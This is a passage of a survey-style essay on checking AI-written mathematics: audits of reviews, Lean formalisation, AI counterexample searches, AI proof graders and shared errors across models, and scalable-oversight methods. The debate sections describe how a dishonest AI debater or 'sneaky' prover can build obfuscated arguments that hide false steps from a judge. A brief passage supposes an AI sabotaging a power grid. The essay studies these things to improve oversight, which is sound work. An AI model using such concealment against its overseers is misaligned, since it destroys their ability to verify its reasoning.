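With the objection withdrawn, Sienicki and Sienicki report that the reviews leave no confirmed substantive error in any of the ten main results. Their evidence is 18 very uneven assessments of individual chapters. One chapter has three assessments, six have two, and three have one. The chapter on quantum games is among those last three, and its only assessment is the one Sienicki and Sienicki had to correct.

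Some reviewers worked through constants or lemmas, while others concentrated on the structure of the argument, the writing, or the match with the Lean statement, so the 18 documents are also not 18 independent readings of complete proofs. For the first chapter, one reviewer independently recalculated an important constant and got the same value, about 0.6044. This is a good sanity check because an error in the normalisation would probably have changed the number. But a matching constant cannot show that each estimate behind the result holds, and the reviewers did not rederive all of them.

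The strongest remaining doubt concerns the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which proposes a limit on the volume of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. One of the two reviewers asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones. The stricter reviewer found no counterexample or false step, but thought several passages were too compressed to check independently. Sienicki and Sienicki call this "verification incomplete", meaning that the checking was not deep enough to support a judgement either way. They distinguish it from a confirmed error, an unresolved gap and an omission that a reader can fill in.

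Averaging the two recommendations would be a mistake, because a reviewer who cannot follow a passage has learned something about the text, while one who raises no objection may have followed it or only skimmed it. The mathematicians who judged the integral of 1/x disagreed in the same way, and more reviewers of this chapter might have done so too. Writing out the compressed passages in full would help more than getting another verdict.

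Later mathematics can sometimes give better evidence that a theorem is true than another review would. One of OpenAI's results concerns the closest vector problem, which asks for the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point. It shows that the problem is hard even if an algorithm only has to come within a factor of n^(1/400) of the shortest distance, where n is the dimension. A preprint by Song shows that the problem remains hard for any factor n^(1/8 − ε), where ε is a small positive number. For a million dimensions, the first factor is about 1.04 and the second is close to 5.6. An algorithm that achieved the smaller factor would also achieve the larger one, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's if it is correct and uses the same assumptions. OpenAI's theorem would then be true even if its original proof contained a mistake.

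The other follow-up papers support less than this. Zhou independently found a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which OpenAI had also refuted, but it is a single pair of groups. OpenAI's theorem gives an infinite family, so the stronger result still depends on OpenAI's argument. Fournier-Facio used OpenAI's technical criterion to build a new example of a non-sofic group, one that finite permutations cannot approximate in a certain sense. People who reuse a method have to understand much of it and may notice if it fails, but they don't check every sentence. Liu's paper on the Ehrhart conjecture is about when equality holds in OpenAI's inequality and does not verify the inequality itself.

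Some of this support is less independent than it looks because the researchers used AI. Zhou and Liu both disclosed help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and Liu also disclosed help from other AI systems. Separate research teams can still miss the same errors if they use the same model. The audit has a similar limitation, because Sienicki and Sienicki organised the project they evaluate, contributed to its reviews, and used generative AI to help write and check their article.

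This evidence supports the theorems much more strongly than the written proofs. All ten main results have formal proofs with no unproved placeholders, and no reviewer found a mismatch that would undermine one of them. A mathematician can reasonably rely on a result after checking its formal statement, but adapting a proof from the Ehrhart chapter will take further work.

### When the truth looked implausible

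Two days after the October release, Proofs and Prompts, a blog run by mathematicians, collected short responses from the community to capture people's gut feeling. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) is the closest thing to a record of whether the results would have passed a smell test at the time. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought of one of the results as "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu thought the group theory section "looked unreal" because almost all the major open problems in his field seemed to have been solved.

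Wu then asked where the file had come from, learned that OpenAI had officially announced it, and went back through the list, this time treating it as news. This was sensible because by October the company had a record of correct results, but he had not yet checked the mathematics. Aaronson wanted readers of his warning signs to avoid this kind of reliance on reputation. On 9 October, in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) himself wrote of "the clever new ideas in all 372 of these papers", although most of the papers had no complete Lean certificate.

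Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The trick replaces a geometric object with one from a different branch of mathematics. Both solutions also used ideas from two papers he knew well. An expert who recognises a method and sees why it might work on a new problem has better reason for confidence than one who recognises only the company's name, but Sauer did not claim to have checked the proofs. Henry Wilton, who cared about more than a dozen of the problems, wrote after a "cursory glance" that the write-ups varied wildly in quality and that checking them all would take months.

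The result Santens called science fiction is a theorem about the Riemann zeta function. The Riemann hypothesis says that every non-trivial zero of this function has real part 1/2. OpenAI's 199-page paper proves that none has a real part above 7/8. Earlier mathematicians had been unable to exclude zeros from a strip of any fixed width.

Several warning signs were misleading in this case. The result was far stronger than anything previously known, but weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called it a strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis. The paper presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible, so the techniques could also have seemed too weak for the problem, which would have counted against the result on Aaronson's 2008 list.

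A check in Lean settled the question within days, and someone outside OpenAI repeated it. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the zeta function, so there was little room for mistranslation. Reading 199 pages would have taken an expert far longer and left more doubt. But the formal statement doesn't explain the method, so mathematicians who want to know why the argument stops at 7/8 still have to read the paper.

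The matrix multiplication result was surprising for a different reason, because it contradicted what many researchers expected. The usual way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ operations. Decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the answer to be 2. It can't be lower than 2, because a computer has to write down all n² entries of the result. In the October release, OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it proved that no method can do better.

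The faster method should have seemed surprising mainly because of the size of the improvement. It lowered the best known exponent by about 0.12, while researchers had lowered it by only about 0.005 between 1990 and 2024. The lower bound contradicted many experts' belief that the exponent is 2. Both results would have seemed suspect on intuition but passed the obvious sanity check, since 2.25 lies between 2 and the previous best of about 2.37. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Andreas Maier (November 2026) reports that the answer was established by outside researchers, who independently proved the faster method, and by a formalisation of the exponent in Lean, which is included in the paper with the lower bound.

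The experts reasonably expected the exponent to be 2, because every improvement had moved in that direction and nobody had found an obstacle. But this expectation is evidence about the claim, not about the particular argument. If the argument passes every other check, a reader has to choose between trusting it and trusting the expectation, and people will weigh the two differently. With a Lean proof, readers no longer have to make that choice once they have checked the statement.

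The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was easier to believe. It implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot succeed with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved it in early November with a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. The system found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson had proposed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, so he would have found the conclusion plausible. That was little evidence that the proof was correct, because a true statement can have false proofs, such as Weber's flawed argument about primes.

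Aaronson (November 2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, reports that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have read and understood it. Because the certificate came first, the experts were already assured that the theorem was true and could read mainly for understanding. They might have read more suspiciously without it. Their success shows that people could follow this AI-generated argument, but it does not test whether they would have noticed a mistake.

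### Errors that nobody has found

These cases include only errors that somebody noticed and made public, so they would look the same whether readers had caught nearly all the errors or only the most obvious ones. The speed of the October withdrawals doesn't show how quickly readers would find the remaining errors, because they tend to find the easiest ones first.

These results also received far more attention than an ordinary manuscript. Thousands of people heard about the October release on the day it appeared, and many had spent years on the problems. An AI-written lemma in a little-read paper might never have a reader who tries it on an example. Even within the release, work on the zeta function will attract more readers than a technical result about an obscure class of graphs. The public record therefore probably overstates how quickly people find errors in AI-written mathematics.

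False alarms are even harder to count, because a mathematician who suspects an error, rereads the passage and realises it was correct has no reason to tell anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki recorded their withdrawn objection and the reason for it, so others can learn from it. If reviewers usually deleted their mistaken objections, published cases would make experts' suspicions look more accurate than they are.

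If two groups checked the same manuscripts separately, readers could estimate how many errors both groups missed. Suppose one group finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The first group has found two thirds of the second group's errors, which suggests that its 20 errors are about two thirds of the total. That would make about 30 errors, of which the groups together have found 25 and missed about 5. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Here the estimate would probably be too low, because some errors are probably easy for everyone to find and others hard for everyone.

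The reactions on the blog cannot fill this gap, because its hosts asked for general impressions and not for the probability that a particular proof was correct. If they had asked for probabilities, researchers could by now have scored them against the withdrawals, repairs and later Lean proofs. Researchers could still do this at the next large release if someone collects the experts' probabilities before the first correction appears.

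## Sanity checks carried out by AI systems

Experts do not have time to look for every error in mathematics, so many have begun to use AI systems for some of their sanity checks. These systems are most useful when they can show a person exactly what is wrong.

### Searching for counterexamples

Counterexample search is a natural check to automate because a theorem usually covers many cases, and a single exception refutes it. A system can find that exception without understanding the proof. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026), a collection of AI-assisted disproofs, gives this asymmetry as a reason to prioritize such searches.

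A person can quickly check a mistake that an AI flags. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real. One was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, where a former student had already pointed out the same problem. He can confirm in minutes that a lemma fails for n = 2, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but five flags are too few to measure how often the AI's flags are right. Even if only 55% were right, five in a row would be correct one time in twenty. He also doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed.

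*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* gives a better idea of how often a search finds something. The researchers had GPT models try to settle 200 randomly chosen conjectures, with up to three attempts at each. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Forty-nine of the counterexamples came from the first attempt, at a median cost of about a dollar per conjecture. New instances of the same models accepted 84% of the proposed solutions, but no expert reviewed the solutions.

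Many of the counterexamples were very simple. Of those from the first two attempts that passed the AI review, the models classified about 60% as "off-the-shelf", meaning they would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with a single vertex. Whoever posed those conjectures probably never meant to include such cases. The models often noted that a counterexample refuted the conjecture only as literally stated, and listed amendments that would rule it out. Someone who knows the subject then has to decide which version was intended and test it.

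### The MathArena study

MathArena, a project that evaluates AI models on mathematics, ran a larger search on finished theorems in October 2026. Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, describes it in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems of arXiv papers and looked for explicit counterexamples, which then went through a verification step and a grading by severity. The results for older and newer papers were:

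| Finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 234 (35.7%) | 83 (60.6%) |
| Edge: the intent is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 183 (27.9%) | 30 (21.9%) |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 200 (30.5%) | 22 (16.1%) |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 39 (5.9%) | 2 (1.5%) |

Nearly two thirds of the older papers had some problem, but most of the problems were harmless or easy to fix. The true share with serious errors could be higher than 6%, because a search for counterexamples can miss them and cannot detect an invalid proof of a true theorem.

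Only two of the 137 newer papers (1.5%) had major errors. At the earlier rate, about eight would have had them, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 1%. The rate of major errors has therefore probably fallen, but the new rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. The drop in minor errors is more certain because it is based on more papers.

Gehrunger thinks a likely explanation is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Many colleagues have told him they do this. The table fits his explanation fairly well, since edge findings fell by about a fifth, minor errors by about half and major errors by about three quarters. Authors who ran a check would presumably correct the serious mistakes and might leave the harmless ones.

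His other suggestion is that recent work is partly AI-generated, and that a model may have a harder time finding errors in an AI-generated argument. This probably explains less of the drop. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks AI progress, and its page *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, while only 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. If the search had missed every problem in a quarter of the newer papers, it would still have found problems in about 48% of the newer papers overall, compared with the actual 39%. Undisclosed AI use could explain the difference. But a counterexample refutes a theorem however well the proof is written, so the search would miss a false AI-written theorem only if its counterexamples were cases that models tend not to try.

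Either way, the errors left in newer papers are more likely to be ones that current models miss. If the same search finds nothing in a new paper, that is weaker evidence that the paper is correct than it would have been in 2025. Specialists could estimate how many errors remain by refereeing a sample of the 83 newer papers in which the model found no counterexample.

### Errors in problems written by experts

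AI-assisted checking has also exposed many errors in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted to test AI models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the June update addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), calls the errors "small but critical", since a small slip can make the expected answer wrong.

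Human reviewers had found far fewer errors. Epoch AI had earlier commissioned second reviews of a random subsample, which found errors in about one problem in 20. If the two reviews covered similar problems and applied the same standard, the human reviewers caught only about an eighth of the errors, but both the problems and the standard may have changed in between. All the models' scores rose after the corrections, while their ranking stayed similar. Some of the models' apparent mistakes had been mistakes in the answer key, as in the physics calculations described above.

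*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar review in more detail. Forty-nine mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions with definite answers. An AI review of the text flagged 16 possible problems, which led to 12 mostly minor revisions and three removals. In later rounds, models tried to solve the questions, and the authors corrected four more answers. Three of the corrected answers matched GPT-5.5 Pro's. The fourth did not, so a model's answer can draw attention to an error even when the model is also wrong.

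Solving the problem independently is a strong check because it doesn't rely on the author's reasoning, and a disagreement is easy to notice. But it requires a definite answer to compare against. A reader of a new theorem usually has only the proof, and has to check each part of it.

### AI graders that read whole proofs

Several groups have tested AI graders on that task. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, built a test called FirstProofGradingBench from the referee reports on First Proof's second batch. They left out one system whose solutions each had many errors, and kept only solutions that the referees unanimously rated either essentially flawless or in need of major revisions. This left three correct proofs and 13 flawed ones, which contained 24 separate errors. To get credit for finding an error, a grader had to quote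 the faulty passage and correctly explain why it was wrong.

The researchers compared two ways of using GPT-5.5 to check proofs. In the plain version, the model reads the whole proof and lists its errors. In the other, it first rewrites the proof as short blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. It then examines each block separately, assuming the results the block relies on are correct. A final step combines the reports. The instructions in both versions included familiar sanity checks, such as confirming that each cited result applies and looking for counterexamples.

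A competition problem shows why the blocks help. One proposition established that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The model detected the difference when the proposition and the lemma were side by side.

In a single run, the plain version found 54% of the 24 errors and the block version found 66%. For both versions, just under a quarter of the reported errors matched nothing in the referees' reports. Some of these may be real errors that the referees overlooked rather than false alarms. The test included only three correct proofs, which is too few for a useful false alarm rate for whole proofs. The detection rate for whole proofs could be higher than 66%, because a grader can reject a proof with two serious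 errors after finding only one of them.

Running the plain version again added almost nothing, while more runs of the block version raised its share from 66% to 71%. So the model mostly missed the same errors each time. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports an older example of this problem, in which GPT-5 accepted 7 of 48 olympiad proofs that all contained critical errors. Neither a majority vote over five judgements nor a reference solution fixed this.

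Barkallah and colleagues also used a weaker model, GPT-5.4 mini, to test both methods on 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error. After eight runs, both methods still missed about 40% of the 109 known errors, although the same model had found around 90% of the errors in AI-written solutions to competition problems. Research mathematics is harder and papers are much longer, so a grader's score on competition proofs is a poor guide to how well it will referee a paper.

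A stricter grader can catch more flawed proofs but also raise more false alarms. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested 21 proofs from the First Proof project, 10 flawed and 11 valid. A plain AI check caught eight of the flawed proofs. The other two relied on false claims in specialist areas the model did not know well. Sun's step-by-step checker had to write out the justification for each step and support every outside theorem with a proof or a precise citation. It rejected all 10 flawed proofs but also failed to verify three of the valid ones.

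In one of those three, experts take for granted that a certain kind of group is linear, meaning that matrices can represent it. The general definition does not guarantee this, so the checker did not assume it. A referee in the field would read the proof as its author intended, but an outsider might well object as the checker did. The sample is also small, and a checker that caught only 74% of flawed proofs would have a one-in-twenty chance of catching all ten.

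Assigning partial credit is harder than accepting or rejecting a proof. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Experts and models then scored the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance agreement, penalizing larger differences more heavily. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. Standard AI graders stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them.

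These figures are agreement scores, not detection or false alarm rates. Models often marked too generously. In one comparison of four models with full marking information, three gave 1.4 to 2.2 points too many on average, even after a majority vote over 16 attempts, and the fourth gave 0.6 too few. Marking without a reference solution is closer to refereeing, because a new theorem has no marking scheme.

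### Wrong proofs in economics

A grader can be useful to an expert even if it misses an error at first. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) tested AI systems on four published economics papers with errors that he had helped to find or correct. The best known is Jean Tirole's 1985 paper on asset bubbles, which has more than 2,000 citations. Tirole claims in one proposition that, under certain conditions, the economy cannot settle into an equilibrium without a bubble. In the proof, he treats the economy as behaving in the long run like a simpler one that pays no dividends, and concludes that the interest rate must approach the simpler economy's level. This does not follow, because the interest rate could grow without limit while capital shrinks toward zero.

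Toda named the proposition and asked whether its proof was correct. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the reviewing service Refine all endorsed the result at first, at least in essence. ChatGPT Pro flagged several points that lacked rigour, but not the decisive one. When Toda then asked it why the interest rate had to approach that level, it recognised the gap immediately, and after several more prompts it produced a counterexample with a complete proof.

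The model was probably not recalling the published correction, which had appeared that month. Toda had switched off web search and the model's memory, and the model's counterexample differed from the published one. Claude also proposed a counterexample, but it violated one of the proposition's assumptions, so even a proposed refutation needs a quick check.

Toda concludes that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but does not find the flaw by itself. His results for two of the other papers only partly fit this conclusion. One paper relied on the claim that a sequence that never converges must keep making jumps of at least some fixed size. ChatGPT Pro rejected this claim on the first prompt and gave the counterexample sin(log(t + 1)), which swings between −1 and 1 forever but more and more slowly. It also found gaps in the other paper's proof on the first prompt, while Claude and Gemini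 initially endorsed both proofs.

Corrections to those two papers had been public for years, so the model may have seen them in training. Toda had also told it which proposition to check, which is more help than a reader with a 40-page paper and no suspicions would have given. More worryingly, every system endorsed Tirole's result even after Toda had narrowed the search to one proposition.

The experiment has two other limits. Toda asked for a counterexample only after a system had conceded a gap, so nobody knows whether starting with a search like MathArena's would have refuted Tirole's proposition. He also describes no trial in which he challenged a correct step. A system that gives in to any persistent expert would look impressive in these conversations but be useless for deciding who is right. Newer models may do better, but repeating the experiment with Tirole's paper would no longer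 be a reliable test because they may have learned the correction.

### Do different models miss the same errors?

Many users ask a second model to check the first one's work. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes how he gives a promising AI argument to two or three other models, asks them what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. The models' objections often save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as confirmation, because "their errors are not independent".

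*QED* reports the same problem when one model both wrote and checked proofs. The two tasks ran in separate calls so that the checker could not see how the writer had reached its argument, but the checker still often missed subtle flaws in its own model's proofs. The same problem may have affected FirstProofGradingBench, where GPT-5.5 checked proofs that came largely from systems built on GPT-5.5 Pro.

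Using a model from another company to check an AI system's reasoning may help less than it seems. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim, using 15 open-weight models from five families. They used simple classifiers, called probes, that predict from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But both models accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family. With another kind of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. Each model's accuracy mattered more than whether the two came from different families.

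Gorbett and colleagues also devised a sanity check for the AI models that do the checking. They give each model a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two models both do this, they share an error that can be detected without an answer key. The test misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers don't contradict each other. In the models' written answers, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the data.

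Other studies found shared errors in different tasks. All nine judges in Kohli's panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a benchmark question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and that more accurate models agreed on errors more often.

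*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, an even higher share of them, 87% on average, chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so when the vote was wrong, some model usually had the correct answer. A lone objection to a proof may likewise be correct, and a majority vote would discard it.

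None of these measurements used research proofs, so they don't show how often two current models would overlook the same false lemma. The matching errors in First Proof and the twelve failed rounds of checks on the Manin constant proof suggest that this happens. Researchers could measure how often by giving several models the same refereed proofs and recording which errors they all miss.

### Choosing where to look

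The checks best suited to automation give a person something specific to confirm. The model may be right about a counterexample, a cited theorem that is missing from its source, or a different answer to the same calculation even if it misunderstood the rest of the paper. A false alarm usually takes a few minutes to rule out. A report that the model found no errors is much harder to use, because it contains nothing specific to confirm and a second model may miss the same errors.

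General advice about where to look for errors can also be partly automated. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small models were up to about 10% less accurate than frontier models at grading competition proofs, and up to about 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof repeatedly. The researchers then used a language model to help design a set of specialised prompts, each aimed at a kind of failure they had seen. This raised accuracy by up to 9.1%, and one small model matched Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models already had the mathematical ability they needed, but a general request to check the proof did not reliably get them to apply it.

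Finding the decisive step in a proof still seems to need an expert, at least when the mathematics is unfamiliar. Toda's question about Tirole's interest rate was short and required no calculation, but he knew which line to ask about. An expert also has to judge whether a trivial counterexample misses the point, whether an unstated condition is a convention of the field, and how serious a gap is, such as the one in ProofCouncil's matroid proof.

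An AI system could avoid the choice by applying Toda's question to every line, roughly as Sun's checker does. On a long paper, this would produce many false alarms. If each sound step had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, a correct 300-step proof would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm, and an expert would have to decide which flags matter.

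## Overseeing AI reasoning that cannot be formally checked

A proof checker cannot settle whether an AI system is right when it recommends a policy, interprets an experiment or argues that a machine is safe, because its argument depends on claims about the world. People can still test the argument, but the results are usually less conclusive than in mathematics.

### What can stand in for a test case

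Testing the reasoning against known outcomes is the closest substitute for a formal check. If an AI system argues that a tax cut will raise revenue, an economist can apply the same reasoning to earlier tax cuts and compare the answers with what happened. A wrong answer is strong evidence against the reasoning, but a right answer is weaker evidence for it because the system may have learned the outcome in training.

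Limiting cases can also test reasoning that cannot be formally checked. A forecast that multiplies the tax rate by today's incomes implies that a 100% tax would collect everything people now earn, although few would keep working for nothing. The forecast might still be accurate for small changes in the rate. Unlike a mathematical theorem, which a single counterexample refutes, a claim about what usually happens can hold despite an exception.

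An AI system cannot have memorised the result of a small new trial or the outcome of a prediction made in advance. But trials have to be large to detect rare failures. A machine that runs 300 times without failing could still have a failure rate of about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, under conditions like those of real use.

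Some arguments cannot be tested in these ways. Suppose a developer argues that a new AI system would never sabotage a power grid it controlled. There are no past cases for comparison, a simulation may differ from the real grid, and waiting for the real outcome would reveal any sabotage too late to prevent it. A reader can still check the calculations and sources, and ask what else the same argument would prove. If it would also have supported approving a system that later failed, the argument is flawed.

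Even errors that are easy to check for get through if nobody checks. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a court filing that cited cases that did not exist. Neither the lawyer nor the trial court noticed, and the court relied on the cases in an order that an appeal court later threw out. The paper also notes that a summary can reverse the meaning of its source by leaving things out, even if every statement in it comes from the source. This is a global error, because looking up the statements one at a time would not reveal it.

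### Critique, prover–verifier games and debate

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. The simplest method is critique, in which a model lists possible flaws in an answer and a person decides whether they are real. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries. Recchia and colleagues caution that the tasks were fairly simple.

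In a prover–verifier game, a capable but untrusted prover writes a solution, and a weaker, trusted verifier decides whether to accept it. In a 2024 version by Kirchner and colleagues, a "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions, a "sneaky" prover learned to write convincing wrong ones, and the verifier learned to tell them apart. On school mathematics, this training made solutions easier to check but slightly less accurate.

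In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human or a weaker AI judge. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's reasoning may be far too long to write out in a form a person could judge, so the debaters explore only one path through it.

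Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which one AI system has written a large change to a program and another reviews it:

1. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input.
2. The author traces the function on that input and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer disputes a single step, which calls a function from a library of existing code.
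4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the installed version differs from the documentation.
6. The human judge looks up the installed version.

The debate begins with a test case and ends with a fact that the judge can check without understanding the program. If the debaters repeatedly split a long calculation in half and pursue the disputed half, 20 rounds narrow a million steps to about one.

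The author's defence has failed if the reviewer wins the last point. If the author wins it, the judge has directly confirmed only one step and has to assume that the reviewer would have raised a better objection if one existed.

Debaters can also exploit vague language. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe experiments in which people played the debaters. A dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it meant. For AI debaters, Barnes and Christiano propose saving a copy of the system that made the statement and letting the opponent question the copy, which has no record of which part of the argument is now in dispute.

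### When nobody can find the faulty step

Another problem, which Barnes and Christiano could not fix, is that debate exposes the faulty step only if the honest debater knows where it is. In an obfuscated argument, a few false steps are hidden among many true ones. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are false.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. The honest debater uses a primality test, which can show that a number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater argues that RSA-2048 has no factors by picking a number X and claiming that there are none below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater cannot tell which. Anyone who could always tell which range contains a factor could keep halving that range and factor the number in about a thousand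 rounds.

This is an extreme case of a global error. The primality test shows that the dishonest argument is wrong somewhere, just as the picture frame showed that Cauchy's proof was. Readers could find Cauchy's mistake by checking whether each step was true of the frame, but nobody can check the claims about RSA-2048 in this way. A judge who insists on seeing the faulty step would therefore ignore good evidence that the argument is wrong.

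Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate. A mistake in the proof of the primality test should be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so it is more reassuring when nobody finds a mistake. But they also studied physics questions, including ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, and for all of them they could construct dishonest arguments that they could not distinguish from honest ones.

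To build such an argument, a debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. They argue that the answer follows from this claim, then defend the claim in the same way. If the answer is wrong and the debater makes ten independent claims of this kind, the chance that all ten are true is about 1 in 1,000. The debater does not need to know which claims are false.

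Spot checks are nearly useless here. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The honest debater can say only that the argument must contain a mistake, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

An expert might recognise from experience that an approach is wrong but be unable to explain this to a judge who lacks that experience. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support an argument only if the argument is small enough for someone to find a single flaw in it, or robust enough to survive several flaws. They believe that many important decisions have no such arguments to support them.

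### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve this problem by no longer requiring the honest side to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover picks a subclaim and predicts whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat these steps on that subclaim, and so on, until a human judges the last one. The prover earns a reward for each correct prediction, and the rewards are larger in later rounds.

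Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the error the same way in the next round, the estimate is off by about 0.01. The prover therefore gains little, and the estimator can win without finding the mistake.

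An honest prover can win too, but only under two main assumptions. It must know the answers to all its subclaims, and its argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims create only a small doubt about the conclusion. Specifically, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number.

Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works. If ten of those 40, chosen at random, turn out to be wrong, the majority disappears. Each of the 40 then has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 4. Now suppose a proof has 100 steps that must all be right, and one chosen at random is wrong. Each step then has a 1% chance of being wrong and the proof always fails, so ρ is 100.

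The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the power of the number of rounds. Ignoring constant factors, five rounds would take about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4, but 10 billion if ρ is 100. The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence much better than long proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate the rest. A safety argument that needs all of its 50 assumptions to hold would have the same weakness as a long proof, even if it contained no mathematics.

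The estimator can defeat a wrong argument whether or not the argument is stable, but it raises a false alarm when a correct argument is not stable enough. The guarantee also holds only on average over many debates, so the verdict in any one debate may be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good enough estimator exists, but their construction would require knowing the true answers, so only experiments can show whether training finds one. They also assume that the human judges the last subclaim correctly.

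An earlier version of the theorem used a mistaken definition of stability, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected.

### Noticing an error and naming it

Most experiments on oversight record only whether a judge reached the right verdict. A judge who rejects a wrong argument for a bad reason gets full credit, although the same reasoning might fail on the next argument. *FindTheFlaws* lets researchers test both whether a judge reaches the right verdict and whether the judge can identify the flaw. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar, and include expert-reviewed explanations of where or why the reasoning goes wrong.

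The errors in the medical dataset are ones a GPT-4 model made when answering 319 exam questions, and clinicians commented on its answers. For 191 difficult science questions, the errors were planted. GPT-4 drafted wrong solutions, and experts revised most of them so that the errors would fool a non-expert.

The researchers also measured how well human experts do:

| Material | Correct verdicts | Errors correctly described |
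|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 57.7% | 34.4% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Sentences about law | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| Sentences about surgery (majority of three clinicians) | 91.1% | 84.6% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 92.3% | 86.7% |

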